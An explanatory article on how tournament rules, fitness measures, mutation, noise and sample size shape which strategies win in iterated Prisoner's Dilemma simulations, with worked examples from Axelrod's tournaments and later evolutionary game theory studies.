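Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only about a quarter of the finals it played. Most of its opponents in those finals were other nice programs, and the kingmakers that had lifted it to first place in the full tournament had usually been eliminated. The margins were tiny. In a final between Tit for Tat, Nydegger, and the program by Tideman and Chieruzzi, for example, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program wins with 1,796 points to 1,795 for each of the others. Axelrod's broader finding that nice programs do well held up much better under the new format, since the eight nice programs together won 99.7 per cent of the events.

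Smaller details of the format can also change the winner. Axelrod had each program play a copy of itself, which helps Tit for Tat because it earns 3 points a round against its copy, while Always Defect earns only 1. In Kretz's eight-strategy tournament, when defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points, leaving out these games changes the winner from Tit for Tat to Always Defect.

Changing the measure of success has a larger effect. Tit for Tat comes last when programs are ranked by matches won, and Rapoport and colleagues found that this ranking had essentially no relation to the ranking by points (a correlation of −0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1). In the 2004 tournament, with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that beat more opponents tended to earn fewer points.

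JOSS, whose unprovoked defections set off costly rounds of retaliation, shows how this can happen. On the published scores it beat twelve of its fourteen opponents, often by only a few points, and came twelfth on total points. (Rapoport and colleagues' text credits another program, Feld, with the twelve wins, but their table of scores gives them to JOSS.)

### Who meets whom

In two-round games, no share of the population is large enough for Tit for Tat to spread if agents meet at random. A small group can still do better than the defectors around it if its members meet each other often enough. The proportion of their games that must be with each other is more than

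(1 − w) ÷ (3 − w)

To outscore the surrounding defectors, cooperators must play more than 1/21 of their games with each other at w = 0.9, as before, and only more than 1/5 at w = 0.5. Even if every game lasts a single round, they need just over a third. A designer who places agents on a grid, with offspring next to their parents, therefore helps cooperation before choosing any strategies.

Visible tags can have a similar effect. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* describes a model in which cooperators help only agents that carry the same tag. If mutations are rare, cooperators become more common than defectors when the ratio of the benefit of help to its cost exceeds (K + 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of tags. With two tags, the benefit must be more than three times the cost, but with eleven tags it only has to be more than 1.2 times the cost. More frequent mutation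 mixes the population and raises the required ratio.

That result depends on how the model represents inheritance. If separate genes control an agent's tag and its behaviour, extra tags no longer help, and the benefit needed becomes very large when mutations are rare.

### Selection and mutation

The designer also chooses how strongly scores affect reproduction and which new types can appear. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) studies both in a Moran process where fitness is exp(β × score), so a larger β means stronger selection. When mutations are rare, a mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the population nearly always consists of a single type. How much time it spends with each type depends on how often mutants of each type arise and how likely they are to take over.

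Suppose 100 agents play the ten-round example, with only Tit for Tat and Always Defect available. A lone Tit for Tat player among defectors is then exp(730β) times as likely to take over as a lone defector among Tit for Tat players, where 730 is the sum of the differences in average scores at every stage of a takeover. This ratio is about 2 at β = 0.001 and nearly 1,500 at β = 0.01. If Tit for Tat players mutate into defectors three times as often as the reverse, the population spends more time defecting than playing Tit for Tat at β = 0.001, but much more time playing Tit for Tat at β = 0.01. García and Traulsen point out that a large enough bias in mutation can reverse any advantage in the game as long as selection is not infinitely strong.

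Stronger selection does not always help Tit for Tat. García and Traulsen also ran the eight three-letter strategies Kretz used. When every strategy could mutate into every other, Tit for Tat was the most common over a wide range of selection strengths (β), and Always Defect overtook it only when selection was very strong. When a mutation could change only one letter, Always Defect took the lead under much weaker selection, and the population spent less time cooperating. Tit for Tat (CCD) and Always Defect (DDD) differ in two letters, so under this rule neither can mutate directly into the other.

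Changing one letter at a time seems at least as natural as jumping to a random strategy, so the large effect of this choice is a problem for the case for Tit for Tat. The mutation scheme can also produce odder winners. If two of the other strategies swap codes, the most common strategy under strong selection defects once and then cooperates forever.

García and Traulsen found a similar effect in a game where agents can contribute to a common fund, take from it without contributing, contribute and also punish those who don't, or stay out for a fixed payoff. When all mutations are equally likely, contributors who punish make up the population most of the time. If agents who stay out rarely mutate into participants, staying out can become the most common choice. García and Traulsen suggest that this rare mutation could represent caution about joining a risky venture. A modeller who treats mutation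 as a technical detail may therefore be making an assumption about the agents' attitude to risk.

The rate of mutation matters as well as its direction. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, placed 1,024 players on a grid. Each player had five evolving probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. At every step, each player played against its eight neighbours, and then offspring of high scorers replaced a fixed percentage of players picked at random.

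When 1 per cent of the players were replaced at each step, low mutation rates led to cooperation and high ones to defection. The threshold was about 2.5 per cent per number if offspring stayed next to their parents, and about 1.5 per cent if they could land anywhere. Faster replacement also favoured defection. When Iliopoulos and colleagues changed the mutation rate during a run, the population moved from defection to cooperation and back.

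Replacing players affects cooperation partly by shortening games. A pair stays together for about 50 rounds if 1 per cent of players are replaced at each step, and for about five if 10 per cent are. But in 50-round games, Tit for Tat can spread against Always Defect once it makes up only about 1 per cent of the population, so shorter games cannot explain why a mutation rate of a few per cent destroys cooperation.

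Iliopoulos and colleagues explain both effects by uncertainty about the opponent. A strategy that adjusts to others' past moves works well when it keeps meeting opponents like those it evolved among. Mutation and replacement make such encounters less likely, so defecting becomes the safer choice. In line with this explanation, players that remembered two rounds kept cooperating at higher rates of mutation per offspring than players that remembered one.

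### Worlds without a score

A designer might hope to avoid many of these choices by setting no objective. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, with populations of up to about 60,000 agents, each with its own small neural network. The agents live on a grid and need water, energy and a material called biomass. They are not scored, but an agent that gathers enough resources can produce a slightly altered copy of itself, and one that runs out dies.

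In one simulation, early agents died on a beach because they could not find their way back to the water, and their remains built up there as biomass. Some populations then evolved to walk inland, collect the biomass and return, which the researchers called mining. Among agents with a built-in compass, mining appeared in all four runs on grids at least 256 squares wide, in three of four on grids 128 wide, and in two of four on grids 64 wide. Three of the four populations on the smallest grid died out.

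Bejjani and colleagues tested whether larger worlds do better simply because they contain more agents and therefore more chances of a lucky mutation. They compared four worlds 512 squares wide with 64 worlds 128 squares wide, so that the total area and number of starting agents were the same. Mining still appeared in every large world, and none of those populations died out, while many in the small worlds did. Four runs is a small sample, but in a larger set of 192 runs, populations in the smaller worlds also died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the larger worlds.

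The starting number of agents made little difference, because populations that began with 128 or 8,192 soon reached similar sizes. The supply of resources mattered much more. With too little biomass, fewer agents survived and mining became less reliable.

The rules also affected how violent the agents became. In a separate world where they could attack each other, one hit normally did 10 points of damage, enough to kill any agent. When Bejjani and colleagues reduced this to 5, the agents evolved to attack less and spend more time looking for food, and the population grew. The change made killing less profitable, which had much the same effect as rewarding peaceful behaviour would have.

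These worlds therefore have a fitness function, even though nobody wrote one down as a score. In John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, the project's leader, Aaron Walsman, says, "Agents that are better at gathering resources reproduce more." The designers chose all the rules for food, damage and reproduction, and these rules determine what counts as doing well.

### What the fitness function already contains

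The ten-round example makes it possible to see how much the choice of score can settle. Keep the two strategies and every move they make the same, and change only what counts as fitness:

| Fitness | Tit for Tat with itself | Tit for Tat against Always Defect | Always Defect against Tit for Tat | Always Defect with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 |
| Both players' points added together | 60 | 23 | 23 | 20 |
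| Own points minus the opponent's | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

Tit for Tat does better than Always Defect if fitness is the players' combined points, and worse if fitness is the difference between their points, whatever share of the population uses each strategy. The outcome depends on how many agents start with each strategy only when fitness is an agent's own points. If a researcher used the second row, combined points, to conclude that evolution favours cooperation, the conclusion would mostly reflect that choice of fitness measure.

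Whoever writes the fitness function decides much of what will be selected, but they can still learn from the simulation, because knowing what counts as success is different from knowing how to achieve it. Axelrod scored programs only on their own points, and the cooperative ones still did best. This was informative because cooperation was not part of the score, and several of the experts he invited had submitted programs that tried to gain by defecting first. The same result would have been much less interesting if he had scored programs on combined points.

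A result also deserves more weight if it holds up under changes that nobody made with that result in mind. Nice programs still succeed when the tournament format changes in this way, but Tit for Tat's own success depends on the format. When a result does change, the point at which it changes can be more useful to know than the winner. A developer can do little with the fact that Tit for Tat won in 1980, but can measure how many rounds two agents usually play together and check whether the number is closer to two or to ten.

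## What do mistakes and chance do to the result?

The calculations so far mostly assume that agents always do what they intend. If agents sometimes make mistakes, two agents trying to cooperate can end up defecting, so a developer also needs to know how often mistakes happen.

Researchers use the word "noise" for three things. Action noise is the chance that an intended move comes out as its opposite. It changes the scores that strategies earn, so it matters however large the population is. Luck in reproduction affects which agents leave copies, as in the Moran process, and matters less as the population grows. Variation between runs is the difference between repetitions of the same simulation with different random seeds, the numbers from which a computer generates its random choices. Running more repetitions shows how large this variation is but does not reduce it.

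### One mistake between two Tit for Tat players

*Include noise*, a page in the documentation for the Axelrod software library that Knight and colleagues used, shows two Tit for Tat players whose moves sometimes go wrong. The mistakes are in bold.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | C | C | C | **D** | C | D | C | D | D | D |
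| Second player | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | **D** | D | D |

After the first mistake, the players take turns retaliating because each copies the other's last move. After the second, both defect, and they will keep defecting until one of them makes another mistake. Each ends up with 22 points instead of 30.

Over a long enough game, two Tit for Tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes: both cooperate, both defect, only the first defects, or only the second does. Suppose the four are equally likely in some round. When each player copies the other, the two one-sided outcomes swap places and the other two stay as they are, so all four are still equally likely. Random flips affect them all in the same way, so they don't disturb the balance either. As mistakes can eventually lead from any outcome to any other, play always settles into this pattern. The long-run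 average is therefore

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25

This is also what two players earn if they choose every move by tossing a coin. The error rate affects only how long it takes to get there. If each move has a chance ε of being flipped, a player's expected score in round t is

(9 + 4m − m²) ÷ 4, where m = (1 − 2ε)^t

At first m is close to 1 and the score is close to 3, but m shrinks towards 0 as the game goes on. With 1 per cent noise, two Tit for Tat players average 2.52 points per round in a game of 151 rounds, the average length in Axelrod's second tournament. They lose much less in the ten-round example, where they expect 29.0 points instead of 30. Longer games help Tit for Tat against defectors, but they also leave more time for mistakes to lower its score.

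Mistakes can also help. Two Tit for Tat players stuck in mutual defection earn 1 point per round without mistakes, but mistakes raise their long-run average to 2.25. In *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Bendor (1993) found that uncertainty about what the other player did can help some strategies that are nice but retaliate, contrary to the general belief that it always hurts them.

### Ways to recover

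Generous Tit for Tat cooperates whenever the opponent has just cooperated, and forgives a defection with some probability g. Forgiving more often ends a round of retaliation sooner, but it also makes defection more attractive to the opponent. Suppose an opponent defects once in a long game and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3), and with probability 1 − g it loses 3 points in the next round (0 instead of 3). Defecting once therefore doesn't pay if

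3(1 − g) > 2, or g < 1/3

A constant defector averages 1 + 4g points per round, which is less than 3 if g is below 1/2. With the standard payoffs, the stricter limit on g is 1/3, so Generous Tit for Tat can forgive up to one defection in three. In the ten-round example, the limit falls to about 0.26 because the game may end before the retaliation comes.

A player using Contrite Tit for Tat keeps track of its own mistakes. If it defects by accident and the other player retaliates, it keeps cooperating instead of retaliating in turn. Two such players are both cooperating again two rounds after a mistake.

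Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, also known as Pavlov, recovers from mistakes by switching moves after a low score. If one of two such players defects by accident, it scores 5 and so defects again, while the other scores 0 and switches to defecting. Both then score 1, so both switch back to cooperating two rounds after the mistake. Against a constant defector, Pavlov keeps switching and scores 0 and 1 in turn, an average of 0.5, while Tit for Tat scores 1 in every round but the first.

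The table compares long-run points per round.

| Strategy | With a copy of itself, 1% noise | Against Always Defect, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Generous Tit for Tat, forgiving 1 in 10 | 2.91 | 0.90 |
| Generous Tit for Tat, forgiving 1 in 3 | 2.97 | 0.67 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 2.95 | 0.50 |
| Contrite Tit for Tat | 2.98 | 1.00 |

Contrite Tit for Tat can repair only its own mistakes. The table doesn't show this weakness, so the strategy looks like the obvious choice. If its opponent is playing ordinary Tit for Tat and defects by accident, the two take turns retaliating until one of them makes another mistake.

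A player can exploit an opponent's generosity by defecting on purpose when the opponent is likely to assume it was an error. In *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), Axelrod describes having an American and a Soviet security specialist play the game at a 1988 conference on US-Soviet relations, with a one-in-six chance that any choice would be reversed. The American defected on six of the nine moves. The Soviet player assumed most of these defections were errors, because he expected Americans to be fairly cooperative. The American said afterwards that she had expected him to think this and had defected on purpose. She scored 25 points and he scored 15. Axelrod calculated that she would have scored 27 and he would have scored 22 if both had played Tit for Tat and been contrite about their own errors.

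### Why studies with noise have different winners

Several research groups have held competitions with action noise, meaning that a player's chosen move is sometimes changed at random. Ordinary Tit for Tat usually does badly in these competitions, but which strategies do well varies between them.

The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund ran a simulated competition in 1992, described in Brembs's review *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (1996). Each strategy was defined by two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and the probability of cooperating after it defects. They picked 99 pairs of numbers at random, added a strategy very close to Tit for Tat, and let all 100 grow in proportion to their scores. Strategies close to Always Defect spread first, at the expense of those that cooperated too readily. Once those cooperative strategies had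 become rare, the near-copy of Tit for Tat took over. It was then replaced by a more generous strategy that forgave about one defection in three. Without a strategy like Tit for Tat, the defectors would have remained dominant.

In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) let strategies respond to their own last move as well as the opponent's. Each of the 40 runs started with a strategy that cooperated half the time, and a new random strategy entered about once every hundred generations. According to Brembs, a strategy close to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift came to dominate in more than 80 per cent of the runs.

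Besides correcting mistakes, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift exploits players that always cooperate. If it defects against one by accident, it scores 5 and keeps defecting. This helps protect the population from defectors. When nobody makes mistakes, unconditional cooperators score exactly as well as Tit for Tat players, so their numbers can grow by chance until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. In a population that plays Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, unconditional cooperators score less than everyone else, so they stay rare.

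In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a tournament to find strategies that cope well with noise. The effective ones were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did. Tit for Tat performed rather poorly.

Axelrod admits that he felt a little protective of Tit for Tat after the news about Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) tested the new strategies against the 63 programs from the second tournament, with 1 per cent noise, and averaged the scores over 20 repetitions. A Generous Tit for Tat that forgave one defection in ten outscored all 63, and Contrite Tit for Tat outscored all but five. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift scored lower than 55 of them.

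Wu and Axelrod then let all the strategies grow in proportion to their scores for 2,000 generations. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift fell below one millionth of the population within a hundred generations. HARRINGTON, the program that had exploited weaker ones in Axelrod's original simulation, again did well for a few hundred generations and then declined. Generous Tit for Tat also faded after some early success. Contrite Tit for Tat ended with 97 per cent of the population. Contrition corrects only a player's own mistakes, so it works best when the other players can correct theirs. By then, most of the strategies that couldn't do so had disappeared.

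Much of the disagreement arises because the studies allowed different strategies. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 study, a strategy's choices could not depend on its own past moves, which excluded Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. In their 1993 study, choices could depend on both players' last moves but not on whether a move had been a mistake, which excluded Contrite Tit for Tat. Wu and Axelrod allowed both strategies, but tested them against programs that people had written for a tournament without noise.

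Wu and Axelrod also entered Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in its pure form, while Nowak and Sigmund let selection adjust the details. Defectors can narrowly invade the pure form. With Axelrod's payoffs, a constant defector averages 3 points per round against it, slightly more than two players of the pure form average with each other once they make mistakes. In one of Nowak and Sigmund's runs, the dominant strategy cooperated after mutual defection with probability 0.946 instead of 1. A constant defector averages about 2.95 against this version, less than the 2.99 that two of its players average with each other. A change of about 5 per cent in one response is therefore enough to stop defectors from invading. The pure form's poor score against 63 other programs does not show that the adjusted form would fail in a population where it was already common.

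The case for some generosity is stronger, because it also helps with human partners. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, had people exchange coins with a programmed partner. One kind of partner returned exactly as many coins as it had received in the previous round, and the other returned one more. When errors sometimes made a gift smaller than intended, people cooperated less with the partner that returned the exact number. The extra coin was enough to overcome this effect. Van Lange and colleagues warn, however, that generosity might backfire if people are more exploitative than the strategies in the simulations.

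A program may also be able to tell accidental moves from intentional ones. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, describe a program that models its opponent's behaviour so that it can recognise a move that doesn't fit. In a 2005 competition with noise, it did best of the entrants that did not collude.

### Axelrod's second tournament with noise

Knight and colleagues re-ran the whole second tournament with 1 per cent noise. The share of cooperative moves fell from 75 to 65 per cent. Several programs from the middle of the ranking moved to the top, and some of the leaders dropped. The new winner cooperated in 61 per cent of its moves, a little less than average, while Tit for Tat cooperated in 70 per cent. Borufsen's program, which can break out of a run of mutual retaliation, came tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat.

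In this field, programs that cooperated less than their opponents tended to do better, the opposite of what Bendor and colleagues found. This does not show that cooperating less is the best strategy under noise, because none of the 63 programs was designed to handle it. In Wu and Axelrod's version of the same field, an added program more forgiving than Tit for Tat outscored all 63. The re-run ranks only the programs that people happened to submit, which may not have included a better response to noise.

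Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the re-run is not entirely fair to the entrants, many of whom would probably have added more forgiveness or some way of correcting errors if Axelrod had announced noise in the rules. Adding noise to an old tournament shows how the existing programs cope with unexpected errors, but not who would have won if the entrants had known about the noise in advance.

Some of the 1980 programs coped very well with noise. In the enlarged field of 272 strategies, the best of them came sixteenth without noise, fifth with 1 per cent noise and third with 5 per cent. Knight and colleagues suggest that their designers had included more mechanisms than the friendly conditions of the original tournament required, and that these became useful once moves started to go wrong.

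### Luck in who reproduces

Even if every move goes as intended, the better strategy can die out by chance. Judging whether a win reflects an advantage requires knowing how often a type would win without one.

Suppose all the agents in a Moran process are equally fit and nothing mutates. Eventually every agent will be descended from a single member of the starting population, and each member has the same chance of being that ancestor. A type's chance of taking over is therefore its share of the starting population. If three value systems start with a third of the agents each, each will take over in about a third of the runs, even if they differ only in name. Every run will still produce a winner, and it would be easy to make up a reason why it won.

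This much luck can hide a real advantage. In the ten-round example with 10 Tit for Tat players and 90 defectors, Tit for Tat always takes over under proportional growth, which involves no chance. In a Moran process, where fitness is the average score and agents do not play themselves, it takes over about 55 per cent of the time. This is far above the neutral baseline of 10 per cent, but someone who ran the simulation once would have an almost even chance of seeing the defectors win. A lone Tit for Tat player among 99 defectors takes over in about 4 per cent of runs, which is four times the neutral baseline of 1 per cent, but anyone who watched only a few runs would probably conclude that Tit for Tat is hopeless.

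Larger populations make luck less important. With 100 Tit for Tat players and 900 defectors, the starting shares are the same, but Tit for Tat takes over about 94 per cent of the time. Action noise, however, lowers the average score of Tit for Tat players by the same amount at any population size.

Removing chance altogether does not always make the result clear. Brembs describes another simulation by Nowak and Sigmund, in which sixteen simple strategies grew in proportion to their average scores under noise, and a tiny number of each kept entering. At some rates of entry, the strategies' shares of the population never settled. Tit for Tat gave way to more generous strategies, exploiters replaced those, defectors replaced the exploiters, and Tit for Tat came back. At some settings these changes were chaotic, so which strategy led depended on when the researchers looked.

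### How many runs are enough?

Axelrod's second tournament had no reproduction and no action noise, but some of its programs made random choices, so a repetition could have a different winner. When Knight and colleagues ran it 25,000 times with different seeds, Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the tournaments and Borufsen's program about 31 per cent. Seven other programs shared the rest, including HARRINGTON with 2.3 per cent. Tit for Tat was therefore the most likely winner in 1980, but there was more than a one-in-three chance that another program would have won.

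Not every difference between the old and new results is due to chance. Danny Champion's program came second in 1980 but twelfth in the reproduction. Knight and colleagues found and corrected a bug in it that let a count of the opponent's cooperative moves carry over from one match to the next. They can't tell whether the bug affected the original tournament. Running more seeds would not help with this kind of problem, because every run uses the same code.

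If a type wins a proportion p of n independent runs, the standard error of that proportion is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a type that wins a third of the time, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points with 100 runs and 2.1 points with 500. Observed results usually fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a type with no advantage and a one-third starting share could easily win 24 to 43 of 100 runs. Winning 40 would be little reason to think it was better than the others. Winning 200 of 500 is the same percentage, but it is more than three standard errors above the baseline and would be good evidence of an advantage.

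The same formula gives standard errors for the published results. Nowak and Sigmund's 80 per cent from 40 runs has a standard error of about 6 points, which is small enough to show that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift usually dominated in their simulation. The 63 per cent from 25,000 runs has a standard error of 0.3 points, so it is a very precise estimate, but only of how often Tit for Tat wins against those 62 opponents under those rules.

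The sample size is the number of runs, not the number of agents or generations. Ten thousand agents that compete in the same world share its history, so an early accident can affect all of them, and their success counts as one result.

A single run can show that something is possible under its rules, such as cooperation spreading in a population that started with only defectors. A researcher can then use the record to find out how it happened. But one win is very weak evidence of how often a type would win. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval after one win in one run is 2.5 to 100 per cent, which includes the neutral baseline for three, ten or even forty types.

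## Is there a strategy that wins everywhere?

Researchers have simulated thousands of tournaments and found no strategy that wins them all, although a few come close. Changing the entrants, the rules or the error rate can change the winner. Game theorists have also proved that no strategy is permanently safe from replacement.

### Why no strategy is safe

According to the folk theorem, a long enough repeated game has an enormous number of equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Any pair of average scores that the game can produce is possible in equilibrium, as long as both players get more than they would from constant mutual defection. To sustain such scores, the players follow a set sequence of moves, and if either departs from it, the other defects forever.

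Suppose both players cooperate in even-numbered rounds, but only the second player cooperates in odd-numbered ones. Over a long game, the first player averages 4 points per round and the second averages 1.5. The second player would do worse by refusing this arrangement, earning about 1 point per round from then on. With the standard payoffs, this is an equilibrium even in the ten-round example. Friendly, hostile and unfair arrangements can all last, so we can't predict much about whether a strategy will prevail just from knowing that it is in equilibrium.

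Evolutionary stability is a stricter test. Write E(A, B) for the score that strategy A expects against B. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M, one of these conditions holds:

- E(S, S) > E(M, S)
- E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M)

A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if any rare mutant does worse against S than S does against itself or, if it does equally well, does worse against other mutants than S does. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that no strategy without random choices can meet this condition in that game.

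A pure strategy always produces the same sequence of moves when it plays a copy of itself. Two Tit for Tat players, for example, always cooperate, so they never use the instruction to retaliate. Suppose a mutant differs from a pure strategy S only in an instruction that S never uses against itself. The mutant and S then play identically against each other and against their own copies, so all the scores are equal and S fails both conditions.

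When two strategies tie, a third can break the tie by triggering instructions they had not used. Suspicious Tit for Tat defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. Against it, Tit for Tat falls into alternating retaliation and scores 23.7 points in the ten-round example, while Tit for Two Tats ignores the opening defection, keeps cooperating and scores 27. Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats score the same against each other and against copies of themselves, so even a few Suspicious Tit for Tat players give Tit for Two Tats the advantage.

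García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain how such ties can end cooperation in a population. Unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among Tit for Tat players, because everyone scores 30 points. A lone defector earns 50 points from each unconditional cooperator and 14 from each Tit for Tat player, so it averages more than 30 once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, because the defector could not have invaded without the unconditional cooperators.

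Defection can be displaced in the same way. In a population of defectors, Suspicious Tit for Tat scores the same as Always Defect. Once it makes up about 10 per cent of the population, a newcomer that cooperates for two rounds and then copies its opponent can spread. The newcomer earns 27 points from each Suspicious Tit for Tat player and 8.1 from each defector, while the defectors earn 10 from each other.

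In a Moran process with 100 agents, a single neutral mutant has a 1 in 45 chance of ever growing to 45 agents and a 1 in 11 chance of growing to 11. In this example, chance is therefore less likely to overturn cooperation than defection. How much time the population spends cooperating also depends on how often each kind of mutant appears.

García and van Veelen tested the theory by simulating strategies as machines with internal states. Each state specifies a move and the next state for each possible move by the opponent. Mutations could add, remove or alter states, with no limit on a machine's size. Games lasted four rounds on average. The populations of 512 and 1,024 agents swung repeatedly between cooperation and defection. Large populations were nearly always at an equilibrium, but none of the equilibria lasted. Indirect invasions caused more than 80 per cent of the departures from equilibrium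 in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

García and van Veelen conclude that cleverer strategies would not stop the cycles, because their argument covers every deterministic strategy, including those no computer could run. They recommend instead studying how new strategies arise. Some strategies can still do better than others, since a population can spend far more time with them.

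### When stability returns

The proof relies on instructions that players never use, so it can fail if players make mistakes. Mistakes eventually lead to every possible sequence of moves, and a mutant that responds differently to one of them will usually earn a different score. Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every sequence. Always Defect meets this condition because defecting is the best reply to someone who will keep defecting whatever happens.

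Mistakes therefore do not favour cooperation in particular. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó (2012) notes that many strategies can be stable when players make errors. Dal Bó instead examines which strategies a population can converge on from a large range of starting mixtures, whatever other strategies are present. Unforgiving strategies fail this test when players are patient and errors are rare.

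Limiting the available strategies can also restore stability, as in the ten-round example with only Tit for Tat and Always Defect. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) combines a limited set of strategies with mistakes. Players decide whether to contribute to a common fund based on how many others contributed before. The strictest conditional cooperators contribute only if everyone else did. Without mistakes, they do only as well as more lenient conditional cooperators. With rare mistakes and a high enough chance of another round, the strictest strategy is evolutionarily stable, but only against the other strategies that the model allows.

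A population may also rarely reach the stable strategies. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) compares 26 strategies in a game where players take turns to move. Only two score more against themselves than any of the other 25 can score against them. These are Always Defect and Grim, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. Yet in one set of calculations, only 5 per cent of populations ended up with everyone playing Always Defect and 18 per cent with everyone playing Grim.

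### Beating opponents and spreading

A strategy that never loses to anyone can still fail to spread. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) identified strategies that let one player fix a relationship between the two players' scores. They called these zero-determinant strategies because each one sets a determinant in the formula for the scores to zero.

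Some of them are extortionate. An extortioner looks only at the previous round and has a fixed chance of cooperating after each of its four possible outcomes. With the right four chances, the long-run averages satisfy

own average − 1 = χ × (opponent's average − 1)

whatever the opponent does. The 1 is the score for mutual defection, and χ is an extortion factor that the player chooses. For χ = 3, a suitable choice is to cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the opponent, and 0 after mutual defection.

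Against a player that always cooperates, this player cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages 3.73 points and its opponent averages 1.91, so its gain above 1 point is three times its opponent's. Against a player that always defects, it soon stops cooperating and both average 1 point. In the long run, it never scores less than its opponent.

An opponent that adjusts its play to increase its own score falls further behind the extortioner, because cooperating more raises its score but always raises the extortioner's by more. Press and Dyson simulated ten such opponents against an extortioner with χ = 5, and all ten ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. An opponent can do better only by refusing to cooperate, accepting a lower score in the meantime, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less.

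But extortioners do badly with each other. If two extortioners with χ = 3 average a and b, then a − 1 must equal 3(b − 1), and b − 1 must equal 3(a − 1). Both equations hold only if a and b are 1, the score for constant mutual defection. In a large population of unconditional cooperators, these extortioners would beat every cooperator they met but stop spreading at 4/9 of the population. Above that share, they meet each other so often that they average less than the cooperators.

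Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, studied a different zero-determinant strategy, which holds every opponent's average score at 2. It beats Win-Stay, Lose-Shift by 2.455 points to 2. But zero-determinant players also hold each other to 2, while Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players earn 3 from each other. Even when Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players started as only 10 per cent of the population, they drove the zero-determinant players to extinction.

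Such a strategy would do better if it could recognise copies of itself. Adami and Hintze calculated that if it cooperated with those copies, it could start at just over 20 per cent of the population and still displace Always Defect. But if its rivals also learned to cooperate only among themselves, it would need to start at more than 69 per cent. Adami and Hintze therefore expect any such advantage to be short-lived.

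Which strategy does best also depends on population size. With only two agents, the winner of their one match is the fitter, so extortion succeeds. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) found that extortion can persist in very small populations, while large ones favour a generous counterpart that Stewart and Plotkin had studied. A generous player never scores more than its opponent, but two of them earn the full 3 points each. Hilbe and colleagues also found that excluding extortioners lowered average payoffs at every population size. Extortioners can drift into a population of defectors, because both earn 1 point there, and they reward newcomers that cooperate. A type can therefore help cooperation start even though it never becomes common.

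### Thousands of random tournaments

These proofs leave open whether some strategy does well in most of the tournaments a researcher is likely to run. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, 2024) looked for one among 195 strategies in about 45,600 tournaments. For each trial, they picked between 3 and 195 strategies at random and ran four tournaments with them: one with a fixed number of rounds, one with action noise, one with a fixed chance of ending after each round, and one with both noise and a random ending.

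Glynatsi and colleagues ranked each strategy from 0 (first place) to 1 (last place) and compared median ranks. The table shows the leaders, with their medians in brackets.

| Tournament | First | Second | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, no noise | Evolved HMM 5 (0.007) | Evolved FSM 16 (0.010) | 4th (0.017) |
| Noise | DBS (0) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.008) | 2nd (0.008) |
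| Random ending | Evolved FSM 16 (0) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.013) | 2nd (0.013) |
| Noise and random ending | Raider (0.022) | MEM2 (0.037) | 4th (0.048) |

The strategies with "Evolved" in their names were trained by computer. DBS is Au and Nau's program for telling accidental moves from intentional ones, Raider is a machine with internal states, and MEM2 switches between Tit for Tat, Tit for Two Tats and Always Defect. A median of 0 means that a strategy won at least half of its tournaments, although the paper's caption says it won all of them.

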